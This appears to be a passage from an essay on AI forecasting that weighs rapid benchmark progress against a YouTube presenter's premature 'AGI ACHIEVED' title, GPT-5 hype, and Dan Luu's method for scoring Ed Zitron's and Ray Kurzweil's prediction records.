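Expecting rapid progress has turned out to be sensible. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments, while the leading models scored under 1%. By November one model had reached 100% on the adapted setup. Rob Wiblin (2026), who hosts a podcast on AI and other global problems, describes how quickly informed opinion changed. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop", and two months later he called them "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession". Wiblin recorded a video on why experts had grown more patient about AGI,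 but the mood had changed again by the time he published it. Roth's February comparison with the early weeks of Covid looks better after such a year.

Wiblin himself wasn't fully persuaded by the evidence up to July. He noted that models still struggled with messy real-world work, and pointed to experiments in which AI managers tried to run a real café and a shop. He argued that whether that gap will close is one of the biggest open questions in forecasting AGI.

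None of this makes Roth's title "AGI ACHIEVED" accurate. Later events can prove a forecast right, but his title reported that something had already happened, and it was wrong on the day he published it. More than twenty months later, OpenAI still wasn't officially using the term for Astra, a far stronger model than o3. The commercial definitions didn't fit o3 either, since it wasn't running billion-dollar companies or earning $100 billion. Even if everyone agreed tomorrow that AGI had arrived, o3 wouldn't be an example of it.

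Progress over several years is also weak evidence of how good any single launch will be. Sam Altman promised that GPT-5 would be revolutionary, but Victor Tangermann reports in *After Disastrous GPT-5, Sam Altman Pivots to Hyping Up GPT-6* that many users found it modestly better and colder. A presenter who had repeated Altman's promise would have misled viewers about the product, even if he was right about where the technology was going. Tangermann's mockery of Altman's next promise now looks dated, because GPT-6 arrived a year later and came close to a perfect score on a test that every leading model had failed that March.

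### Keeping score

Sceptics can have worse records than enthusiasts. Ed Zitron, a writer and podcaster, has built a large following by arguing that the AI boom is a sham. *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, by the programmer Dan Luu, reviews his predictions and finds them generally wrong. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", but its revenue grew by 22% in both 2024 and 2025, and by 30% in the first half of 2026. He also said that Google's forecast of 500 million users for its Gemini app was so unrealistic that the company's chief executive should be fired, but the app reached 750 million users.

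Luu's method matters more here than the verdict. To avoid picking only the most embarrassing examples, Luu asked ChatGPT to list Zitron's predictions without favouring right or wrong ones, then read the original posts and corrected ChatGPT's errors. Luu left out predictions that nothing could disprove, which sometimes helped Zitron. A Reddit user had mocked him for predicting OpenAI's collapse, but Luu found that he had said OpenAI would either collapse or raise much more money, and it raised the money. Luu checked the reasoning separately, since a prediction can be right by luck or wrong despite good reasoning.

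This check is limited because ChatGPT's list may not be representative and Luu plainly has no patience for Zitron. But Luu has been just as hard on optimists. Admirers of the futurist Ray Kurzweil credit him with 86% accuracy, while Luu's count of the same predictions came to 7%. Luu quotes the security researcher Michał Zalewski, who argues that such people stay popular because firm, provocative positions attract followers and invitations, and saying "there's some merit but also some hype to AI" does not. The same incentive applies equally to presenters who announce AGI and writers who announce the end of the boom.

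Nobody has published a check like this on Roth. A fair reviewer would sample his several hundred videos at random instead of starting with the most sensational titles, and would separate his own claims from those he relays. For example, the forecast that the singularity might begin in mid-2025 would count as Alan D. Thompson's unless Roth endorsed it in the video. The reviewer would count "AGI ACHIEVED" as a factual error but exclude "It JUST happened," which is too vague to prove false.
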